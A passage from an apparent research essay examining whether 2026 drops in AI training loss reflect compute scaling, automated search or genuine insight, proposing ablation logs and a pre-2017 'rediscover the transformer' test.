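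Delayed scaling alone can make loss drop suddenly. Suppose training compute normally grows about fourfold a year and the transformer curve from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues applies. The avoidable loss then falls by about 12% a year. If a laboratory keeps its training compute constant for two years and then makes up the lost growth in six months, its avoidable loss stays flat for two years and then falls by 23% in half a year, with no new ideas or extra experiments.

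The timing also favours gw's explanation, at least for the start of the acceleration. OpenAI must have begun training its early 2026 models some months earlier, and Anthropic's estimate suggests that AI was leading very little research even in February. Pachocki himself says a burst of AI-made advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Automated research may still have contributed to the models released later in 2026. Raschka asks for the same plot against training compute instead of time, which would show how much of the fall is due to scale.

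In December, Jared Kaplan, whose scaling rule Chinchilla replaced, responded as Anthropic's chief science officer with the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows loss falling over time at both companies, but warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates how much this matters with GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

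OpenAI's loss trend bends in 2026, but the trends in two broad capability indices do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the indices but not the loss.

### Data that would separate ideas from trials

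A loss curve combines the effects of compute, data and methods, so neither company's curve can settle the question. A laboratory could separate out the effect of compute by retraining models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, which suggests the methods became 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains a small version of the 2026 model with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, which would make the gain at constant scale 2.5 times.

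Davidson expects this correction to be small, because companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months earlier. The correction is large over a decade, as the LSTM comparison shows. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until training compute is large enough.

Even a figure corrected in this way would combine the effects of ideas and trials. To separate them, a laboratory would have to remove each change from the 2026 recipe in turn and retrain, as Gundlach and colleagues did with public methods. It would also need a log of where each change came from and how many candidates the researchers or agents had tested before finding it. A change worth 20% should be credited to search if it was the best of 5,000 variations on a known component, but to insight if somebody predicted it from a theory and confirmed it in three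 runs. Laboratories that use agents may already have such logs, since agents record what they try.

### Whether the insight has to be human

Mathematical results from 2026 make it hard to argue that only people can supply insight. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. One prompt can start a very long series of attempts, so this does not rule out search inside the model. But if the model had succeeded mainly by trying cases, most of its results should be counterexamples, which a program can find without understanding why a conjecture fails. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared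 with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A general proof covers cases that nobody has checked, which comes close to meeting one half of the definition of insight used here. It is less clear whether AI has met the other half, changing the formulation, because people had posed the problems.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on the knowledge of 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, according to *'It's Soon'* (2026) in *The Free Press Journal*. The answer would not be in the system's training data, and the system would have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time rather than as a force.

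The equivalent for machine learning would be to train a system on text and code from before 2017, ask it to improve machine translation, and see whether it arrives at the transformer. This test would probably be easier than Hassabis's. Researchers had used attention in recurrent networks since 2014, and in 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues published a small sentence-comparison model that used attention without recurrence. The transformer would also score well in evaluation, since transformers beat LSTMs even at tiny sizes. However, the original transformer needed a learning rate that rises gradually at the start of training. A system that tested the design with settings meant for recurrent networks might reject it, as Prime Intellect's agents rejected Soap.

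The testers would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data and, if the system was itself a transformer, hide its own code from it. They should count the candidates it tries and compare its results with random sampling from the same building blocks. Reaching the transformer within a dozen experiments would be strong evidence of insight. If the system needed ten million, that would show that search can also find the transformer, but only with more experiments than anyone could have afforded in 2016.
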